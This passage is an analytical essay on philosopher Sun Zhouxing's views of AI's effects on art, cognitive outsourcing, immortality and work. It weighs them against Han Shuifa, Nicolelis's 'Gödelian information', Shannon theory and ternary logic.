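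He is gloomier about art. Painters could believe in their own originality when they worked from "small data", but software now draws on more pictures than anyone could know. Sun told Su about an exhibition of AI-assisted oil paintings in the first half of 2026, guided by Pan Yunhe, a former president of Zhejiang University. Its database held 600,000 images, which Sun said a person could not get through in a lifetime. At eight hours a day, viewing them all would take less than three and a half years at a minute each, but over a century at half an hour each, so his claim holds for anyone who studies each image closely.

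The database makes it harder to believe that a work is original, but it does not make the work less original. If someone in Lima painted the same picture in 1950, the painter in Hangzhou was never the first, and the database only takes away a useful ignorance of that fact. Sun also expects artists' complaints about copied styles to fail because the artists can't find a "subject" to blame. But companies are easy to find. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A better reason to expect the complaints to fail is that copyright generally protects particular works, not styles.

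Other Chinese scholars describe similar losses, none of which requires a machine with aims of its own. Hu and Wang (胡, 王, 2026), in *社会生产的自动化及其后果* ("The automation of social production and its consequences"), argue that AI has extended automation from material wealth to the production of meaning. They expect ways of life to become rigid, people to watch one another constantly, and a "transparent nihilism" to grow. Wei and Ma, who deny that a posthuman era has begun, also warn that cyborg life makes people's ways of living more alike.

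### Cognitive outsourcing

Sun's most serious charge against obedient AI is that it endangers the human brain. In a summer 2026 lecture at Fudan University, he argued that "cognitive outsourcing" (认知外包), or handing reading, writing and thinking to machines, greatly extends what people can do but carries a "fatal" danger, the atrophy of the brain. Shangguan News (上观新闻, 2026) summarizes the argument in *AI时代认知外包* ("Cognitive outsourcing in the AI era"), a short item that Sina reprinted. Machines now do some of the reading and writing that students used to learn from, so a finished essay no longer shows that a student has thought about anything.

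The worry was widespread that autumn. In *专家称人类正在把大脑外包给AI* ("Expert says humans are outsourcing their brains to AI"), Sina Finance (2026) reports a lecture by Wang Min'an of Tsinghua University, who said that people who outsourced their intelligence would become animals with only their senses left. In October the historian Ge Jianxiong compared the brain to the caecum, the pouch of the gut that the appendix is attached to. He said the caecum had shrunk as people ate more cooked and refined food. In *过早依赖AI，人的智能可能退化* ("Relying on AI too early may make human intelligence degenerate"), the *Xinmin Evening News* (新民晚报, 2026) quotes his fear that a similar decline in the brain would affect far more than one generation.

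Ge's comparison conflates two kinds of decline. An organ shrinks over evolutionary time because people with a smaller one have no fewer children, and one generation's laziness does not change the genes it passes on. But skills can disappear between generations without any biological change, because parents and teachers who can no longer write a sustained argument can't teach children to do it.

The evidence for lost skill is better than the evidence for a shrinking brain. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes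 at the centres may explain part of the drop. It also concerns experts who already had their skill, whereas Sun's students might never acquire theirs.

### Immortality and boredom

Jiang's summary gives only the conclusion of Sun's argument that escaping death through AI would amount to extinction, but a plausible version of the argument goes like this:

1. To be a natural human is, among other things, to be mortal.
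2. Anyone who escapes death through AI is therefore no longer a natural human.
3. If everyone escapes death in this way, no natural humans remain.
4. A kind with no members left is extinct.

The reasoning is valid, but it doesn't support everything the word "extinct" implies. Biologists speak of pseudoextinction when a species disappears by evolving into another, so that its descendants live on. Humanity's end through immortality would be of this sort. Nobody would have died, and the people involved might remember their former lives and be glad of the change. Hawking's robots would leave no such survivors, so fearing one outcome is not automatically a reason to fear the other.

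The third step also requires everyone to take part, and the first is open to dispute. A person who stopped ageing could still die in an accident, so long life alone doesn't remove mortality. Sun could answer that a finite life makes choices matter, since someone who spends ten years on one career can't get those years back for another. If nothing could ever run out, people might still choose, but they would have much less reason to choose now.

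The philosopher Bernard Williams took this further in *The Makropulos Case* (1973), an essay about a fictional woman who has been 42 for three centuries and finds everything tedious. Williams argued that an endless life would eventually exhaust the desires that give a person reason to go on. If she acquired entirely new desires, it would be hard to say why that future should matter to her now. John Martin Fischer replied that some pleasures, such as music, stay good when suitably spaced. Williams's argument links Sun's claim about extinction to Sun's worry about an "age of long life and boredom", though long lives without work might be enough to cause boredom even without immortality. Sun told Su that the two hard problems would be organizing leisure for everyone and working out who will support the unemployed.

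The best-known evidence comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed in 1929. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel (1933), in *Marienthal*, found that the unemployed borrowed fewer library books although they had far more time to read, and that men in particular lost track of their days. But they were also poor and wanted their jobs back, so the study cannot show how people would live with a secure income and no expectation of work. Sun offers a small counterexample. He told an audience in 2020 that he had put off revising *The Philosophy of the Anthropocene* until the pandemic left him extremely bored at home, and then he finished it.

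### Han Shuifa's reply

Han's article appeared in June 2019, the same month as Sun's article on Marx. It doesn't name Sun, but it attacks a mood that Sun often expresses in his later interviews. Han finds a contradiction in popular opinion, which refuses to accept that human beings must change yet despairs at how fast machines are changing. In that view, an ever weaker human intellect somehow builds an ever stronger artificial one and then submits to it.

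Han answers that people raise their own intellect as they invent and improve AI. If they had stopped developing, he argues, AI would have stayed at its present level and could not threaten anyone. He accepts that AI may destroy jobs and create new inequalities, and that nobody knows where displaced workers will go. But he thinks the proper attitude is "reasonable optimism", because nobody knows enough about human potential to announce its end.

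He supports this with a thought experiment in which some early *Homo sapiens* object to cooked food because it would change people's bodies, make some of them cleverer and so increase inequality. Had they won, he argues, today's conservatives would have no civilization to defend. Ge uses cooking as an example of what a body can lose, but Han treats it as a gain for the species. Han's biology is imprecise, since humans controlled fire before *Homo sapiens* existed. His appeal to hindsight also weakens his argument, because everyone who now judges the change a success is a product of it.

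The main weakness in Han's claim is that "people" can mean different groups. The engineers who build an AI system may well become more capable, and humanity as a whole can do more with the system than without it. But someone who asks the system to write a letter does not necessarily get better at writing. Han's claim can therefore be true of some people while Sun's fear of cognitive outsourcing is true of others. And once AI helps to improve AI, its makers may not improve as much as it does.

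Han's fallback is that people will deliberately continue their own evolution through gene editing, implants and direct links between brain and computer. Jürgen Habermas opposed selecting embryos because he thought it would undermine a child's sense of being the author of her own life. Han criticizes him for treating present human nature as permanent. He says that human dignity is an achievement that keeps developing, and that a humanity unable to change would be heading for elimination. He thus recommends something very like the technological human as the way to survive, whereas Sun sees it as the end of the natural human. Because the devices would be expensive, Han also wants everyone to have access to them, since otherwise the people who were already ahead would be best placed to keep up with the machines.

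## What Sun thinks can be kept and what should be done

In his 2026 lecture at Fudan University, Sun asked whether there is any field AI cannot enter, which he called AI's "last remainder" (最后的剩余). He took his answer from a book by Nicolelis, 《脑机革命》 ("The brain-machine revolution"). Sun and colleagues list art, philosophy and non-technical knowledge as his examples of what remains. He was blunter in November, when, Su reports, he said at an exhibition opening in Shanghai that the art business is "over" if nothing lies beyond digital expression.

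### Two kinds of information

Nicolelis, an emeritus professor at Duke University, pioneered linking brains to machines. Chen (陈, 2026), in *米格尔·尼科莱利斯做客天大"北洋大讲堂"* ("Miguel Nicolelis lectures at Tianjin University"), recalls Nicolelis's best-known demonstration. At the opening of the 2014 World Cup in Brazil, a paralysed patient kicked a ball using an exoskeleton that responded to brain signals.

Shannon information measures how much a message reduces uncertainty. It is named after Claude Shannon, who published his theory of communication in 1948. If the possible messages have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the average information in bits is *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ. A fair coin gives one bit per toss, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives only 0.47, because the result is more predictable. The measure doesn't depend on meaning, so news that a war has ended may carry as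 many bits as news that it has begun.

Nicolelis and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel use "Gödelian information" to mean continuous information that exists in the biochemical processes of a living body and carries meaning for that body. They believe a digital computer can process only Shannon information.

In *Miguel Nicolelis*, a filmed interview from The Mind of the Universe, Nicolelis describes a good example of Gödelian information, though he does not use that term. Sensors in the feet of the exoskeleton measured the pressure of each step, and the device passed this signal to the skin of the patient's arm, where feeling remained. Once the team had adjusted its speed and strength, patients reported that they were walking on their own legs, and they could tell grass from sand or hot asphalt. The pressure readings are Shannon information, which any computer can store and copy, but the feeling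 of sand underfoot existed only in the patient.

Sun understandably calls this the best defence of natural humans that science offers. He has given up on traditional metaphysics, so he cannot appeal to an immortal soul, but Nicolelis gives him a physical difference between brains and machines. Nicolelis has also spent his career joining the two and has no obvious professional reason to claim that they differ.

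Sun Xiangchen, a philosopher at Fudan, is less interested in defences of this kind. In *哲学AI* ("Philosophical AI"), Sun Xiangchen, Jia and Zhang (孙向晨, 贾, 张, 2026) criticize a "negative" philosophy of AI that stops at trying to establish an "ontological isolation" between humans and machines. They want philosophers to supply concepts for AI's development. Zhang has an interest in that outcome as president of Microsoft AI Asia, but Sun Zhouxing still needs to show that the isolation is real to answer their criticism.

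### Does being continuous keep computers out?

Engineers routinely turn continuous processes into numbers. A compact disc records the height of a sound wave 44,100 times a second and rounds each measurement to one of 65,536 levels. According to Shannon's own theory, if a signal contains no frequency above *W*, 2*W* measurements a second determine it completely. Rounding adds an error, which engineers can make as small as they like.

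Noise also limits how much detail matters. Shannon showed that a channel with bandwidth *W* and a signal-to-noise ratio of *S*/*N* can carry at most *W* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*) bits a second. With a bandwidth of 5,000 hertz and a signal a thousand times as powerful as the noise, the limit is about 50,000 bits a second. Living tissue is warm and noisy, so differences far below the noise level are unlikely to carry information to the next cell.

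Nicolelis accepts part of this, saying in the interview that digital processes "can approximate" analog ones but cannot emulate them. *Turing is among us* makes the opposing case that nobody has yet invented a mechanical process of computation that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could not in theory approximate to any desired precision. This does not quite refute Nicolelis, who denies that the brain is a mechanism, but it means he needs a reason other than continuity for his claim about emulation.

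In a 2015 interview with Kathleen Miles, he compared the brain to the weather and the stock market, whose behaviour diverges from the equations meant to predict it. But weather is hard to predict mainly because small errors in the starting data grow, and a computer can still simulate a realistic storm. He also argued that nobody could rerun evolution and get the same brain. That is probably true, but copying something doesn't require repeating its history.

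In *The Brain, In Theory*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette develops the point about evolution more carefully, arguing that the brain is not a computer because no one engineered it. Wang (王, 2026), in *大脑是不是一台计算机？* ("Is the brain a computer?"), explains that for Brette the strengths of connections between brain cells are not settings an outside user can adjust, since they keep changing by themselves. Still, something can be calculated without being a computer, as astronomers do with the orbits of planets.

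A better argument for Nicolelis's conclusion is that a simulated brain might reproduce what a person says and does without feeling anything, just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet. Nobody knows whether a simulated brain would feel anything. Lived experience may therefore be beyond machines, but the continuity of biochemical processes does not prove that it is.

The idea is named after Gödel, but his theorem gives it little support. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if a consistent set of axioms is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and a machine could check its proofs, then there is some arithmetical statement that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove. Nicolelis told Miles that Gödel had shown that mathematicians need intuition. The usual argument is that people can see that such a statement is true even though the axioms cannot settle it. But they can see this only if they know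 that the axioms are consistent, and a machine given that assumption can draw the same conclusion. The theorem is also about whole numbers, which are discrete. Alfred Tarski later showed that every statement in the elementary algebra of the real numbers, which are continuous, can be proved or disproved from its axioms.

In Singularity Weblog's *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel*, the two men discuss 23 predictions that could prove their theory of the brain wrong, which is more than most defenders of human uniqueness offer. Nicolelis told Miles that text written by a computer would have no metaphors, second meanings or irony, and that a computer would always give the same answer to the same situation. Some of this has already proved wrong, since language models now produce metaphor and irony on request and often answer the same question differently when asked twice.

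### Work, judgement and worth

Machines can take people's jobs even if they never feel anything, as cash machines took over part of bank tellers' work. Wang recounts that when Brette questioned whether "coding" was a good metaphor for the brain, DeepMind researchers replied that AlphaGo had succeeded without any theory of neural coding. Nicolelis does not think his theory protects workers. Brasil 247's *Nicolelis alerta para riscos da IA e critica data centers no Brasil* (2026) reports his warning that advancing AI without public debate threatens work, education and democracy. Lived experience protects a job only where customers want the experience itself, as when a grieving parent wants to talk to someone who has also lost a child.

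The defence also doesn't single out natural humans, because a rat has continuous biochemical processes too, and so would a person with edited genes and a brain implant. In Genetic Literacy Project's *The brain is not computable* (2013), Nicolelis dismisses the idea that computers will replicate the brain but expects humans to increasingly assimilate machines, which is close to Sun's technological human. Gödelian information therefore separates living things from machines. This helps Sun if the danger is that machines will replace people, but it doesn't help preserve natural humans if the danger is that people themselves will change.

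Sun has a further problem because he doubts that people have any standing to judge a mind far more powerful than their own. If they have none, they may also have no standing to declare that it lacks lived experience, so he cannot hold this doubt and still be sure that such experience is left to humans alone.

Sun's doubt goes too far in mathematics, where people can check work they could not have done. Xinzhiyuan (新智元, 2026), in *人类最后只剩签字权？* ("Will humans be left with only the right to sign?"), interviews Shen Yang of Tsinghua University about 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI had released. Shen expects machines to produce mathematics faster than people can understand it, and he separates certifying a result from understanding it. A proof checker can certify a long proof by testing each step against a small set of rules. No comparable program can certify that a painting is good or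 that a machine means well, so Sun's doubt is harder to answer in those cases.

Sun told Su that, as a small test, he wanted to exhibit works by painters beside works by AI without saying which was which. If visitors cannot tell them apart, whatever remains distinctly human about painting is not visible in the finished picture, though it might still lie in the making.

Suppose, though, that Sun is right and some experiences belong only to people. In *AI无法取代人，是一种"修辞性的安慰"吗？* ("Is 'AI cannot replace people' a rhetorical comfort?"), Xu Ben (徐贲, 2026) asks why that should make them valuable. He was responding to a May 2026 speech in which Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AI amplifies human abilities without changing human purpose. Xu objects that Nelson Mandela and the fraudster Bernard Madoff both had purposes. He thinks such slogans attribute to everyone the purposes of a person whose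 reason is fully developed, an ideal from Aristotle and Kant. He adds that one could just as well say that AI cannot replace human loneliness, emptiness and boredom.

This applies to Sun's remainder, the part of human life that he thinks machines can't have. His examples are art and philosophy, but a toothache is as biochemical as writing a poem, and the boredom he wants to cure is also a lived experience. He therefore needs a reason to value art and philosophy other than that machines can't have them.

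Xu's test, however, leaves out that pain gives others a reason to help the person who feels it, whether or not that person's purposes are admirable. If people can suffer and machines cannot, then people have a claim to protection even after machines outperform them at everything. Rats would have the same claim, but this may still be the most useful point Sun can take from Nicolelis.

### From binary to ternary

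Sun also wants civilization to move from a two-element system (二元制) to a three-element one (三元制), as he put it at Fudan. When he spoke with Su he used 三进制, the ordinary Chinese word for base-3 arithmetic, but he explained it as adding "I don't know" to "yes" and "no". He said that binary thinking works by opposition and that binary is not naturally the best system. At the end of November 2026 he told Su that he would soon publish an article about this, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December.

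He confuses base-3 arithmetic with three-valued logic. Base-3 arithmetic is a way of writing numbers. Eleven, for example, is 1011 in binary (8 + 2 + 1) and 102 in ternary (9 + 2). The digit 2 stands for a quantity, not for "I don't know". Three-valued logic is a way of reasoning with statements that may be true, false or undetermined, and it works with any number system.

Ternary arithmetic has respectable supporters. Wan Jingyou (万精油), in *三生万物* ("Three gives birth to all things"), calls balanced ternary, which uses digits for −1, 0 and 1, the most beautiful and best of all number systems, while granting that binary has inherent advantages. By one common measure, the number of digits multiplied by the number of states each digit can take, base 3 is about 5% more efficient than base 2. Engineers at Moscow State University built a working ternary computer, the Setun, in 1958. But binary became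 the standard because circuits that only have to distinguish two states are simpler and more reliable.

Binary machines already handle "I don't know". A hospital computer can use two bits to record whether a patient is allergic to penicillin:

- 00 means no, and the doctor may prescribe it;
- 01 means yes, and the computer blocks the prescription;
- 10 means not known, and the computer asks for a test.

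The combination 11 is left over. With more bits, the computer could store a probability, which is more informative than a third value because a 5% risk and a 60% risk call for different decisions.

Whether a machine admits ignorance depends mostly on what its makers reward. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On a question with four options, a blind guess scores a quarter of a point on average, so guessing is better than admitting ignorance. The examiner can change this without a new number system by deducting half a point for a wrong answer. The same guess then loses an eighth of a point on average, and "I don't know" becomes the better reply.

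Using ternary would not bring computers any closer to Gödelian information either, since three separate values are as discrete as two. Sun's proposal makes more sense as advice to people. When a government is unsure about a treatment, one workable response is to forbid it for five years while researchers study it.

### What art and philosophy should do

According to Shangguan News, Sun thinks that people should hold on to questioning, imagination and premonition, and that art and philosophy are humanity's last shelter. This is his answer to cognitive outsourcing, but he doesn't explain how a teacher could tell a student's own question from one a machine suggested. An oral examination would be one way to do this.

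Sun advises artists to compete on ideas rather than technique, because he thinks software has made originality and technical skill harder to rely on. He told Su that it does not matter whether a work is made by hand or with AI as long as it conveys its idea, and he asks artists whether they have a great idea that can move people. Art schools can help by spending less time on copying and more on how to express present-day life.

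But the advice conflicts with his defence of natural humans. An artist can often put the idea of a work into a sentence, and language models write sentences well. The movement of a hand across a canvas is much closer to what Nicolelis means by Gödelian information. The painter Sun Yao, whom Su interviewed alongside Sun Zhouxing, values this physical struggle with the canvas. Sun Zhouxing calls handwork a foothold for bodily memory, but says it matters less and less to civilization.

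His favourite example points to a better rule. Around the G20 summit in Hamburg in 2017, by his account, a thousand performers covered themselves in mud and walked six kilometres like zombies to protest against politics under the rule of technology. A machine could have generated the idea and a convincing video of it. But the performance moved Sun as an action by individuals trying to change society, and that required a thousand people to turn up.

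Sun thinks philosophers should plan for long lives, create new kinds of happiness and meet spiritual needs. He intends to write on philosophical psychology, including counselling and therapy. This work would address the boredom he fears, and counselling at least is something people can provide. His call to plan for long lives remains vague. Someone who retires at 65 and dies at 79 has 14 years to fill, but someone who retires at the same age and lives to 120 has 55, which concerns pension funds as much as philosophers. Xu's essay draws on a theory in evolutionary psychology that people who grow up amid danger and scarcity tend to pursue immediate rewards, because long plans seldom worked out for them. If that is right, people need a secure income before they can make much use of a philosophy of long life.

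### Money, debate and letting be

Sun wants society to redistribute wealth. He told Su that welfare states were already prepared and that he believed China was preparing too. According to a Yicai headline from earlier in November, China's main planning agency promised to watch AI's effect on jobs and to provide basic social security for all. Sun Yao said he would welcome not having to sell his work, provided that society first found a way to support artists without commerce. Sun Zhouxing does not solve that problem. If machines do most of the work, wages can no longer pay for most benefits, so the money would have to come from taxes on profits or from public ownership of the machines. Sun Zhouxing describes the loss clearly but does not choose between these two sources of money.

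He calls for public debate because ordinary people lack influence over technology, but this proposal has a similar gap, since he names no assembly, regulator or vote through which their opinions would count. Nicolelis also calls for public debate, and his targets in Brazil include the building of data centres. A data centre needs a site and electricity, so the public at least has a definite decision to argue about.

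For individuals, Sun recommends openness and relaxation. He defines openness as tolerating contradictions, including one's own, because the world is already broken and full of conflict. Relaxation, or "let be", means not straining or wanting too much. This advice may ease anxiety, but it will not help an unemployed accountant pay rent, and it does little to change even small habits. In the Sina interview, Sun admits that he tells children to stay off their phones but cannot control how long he spends on his own phone.
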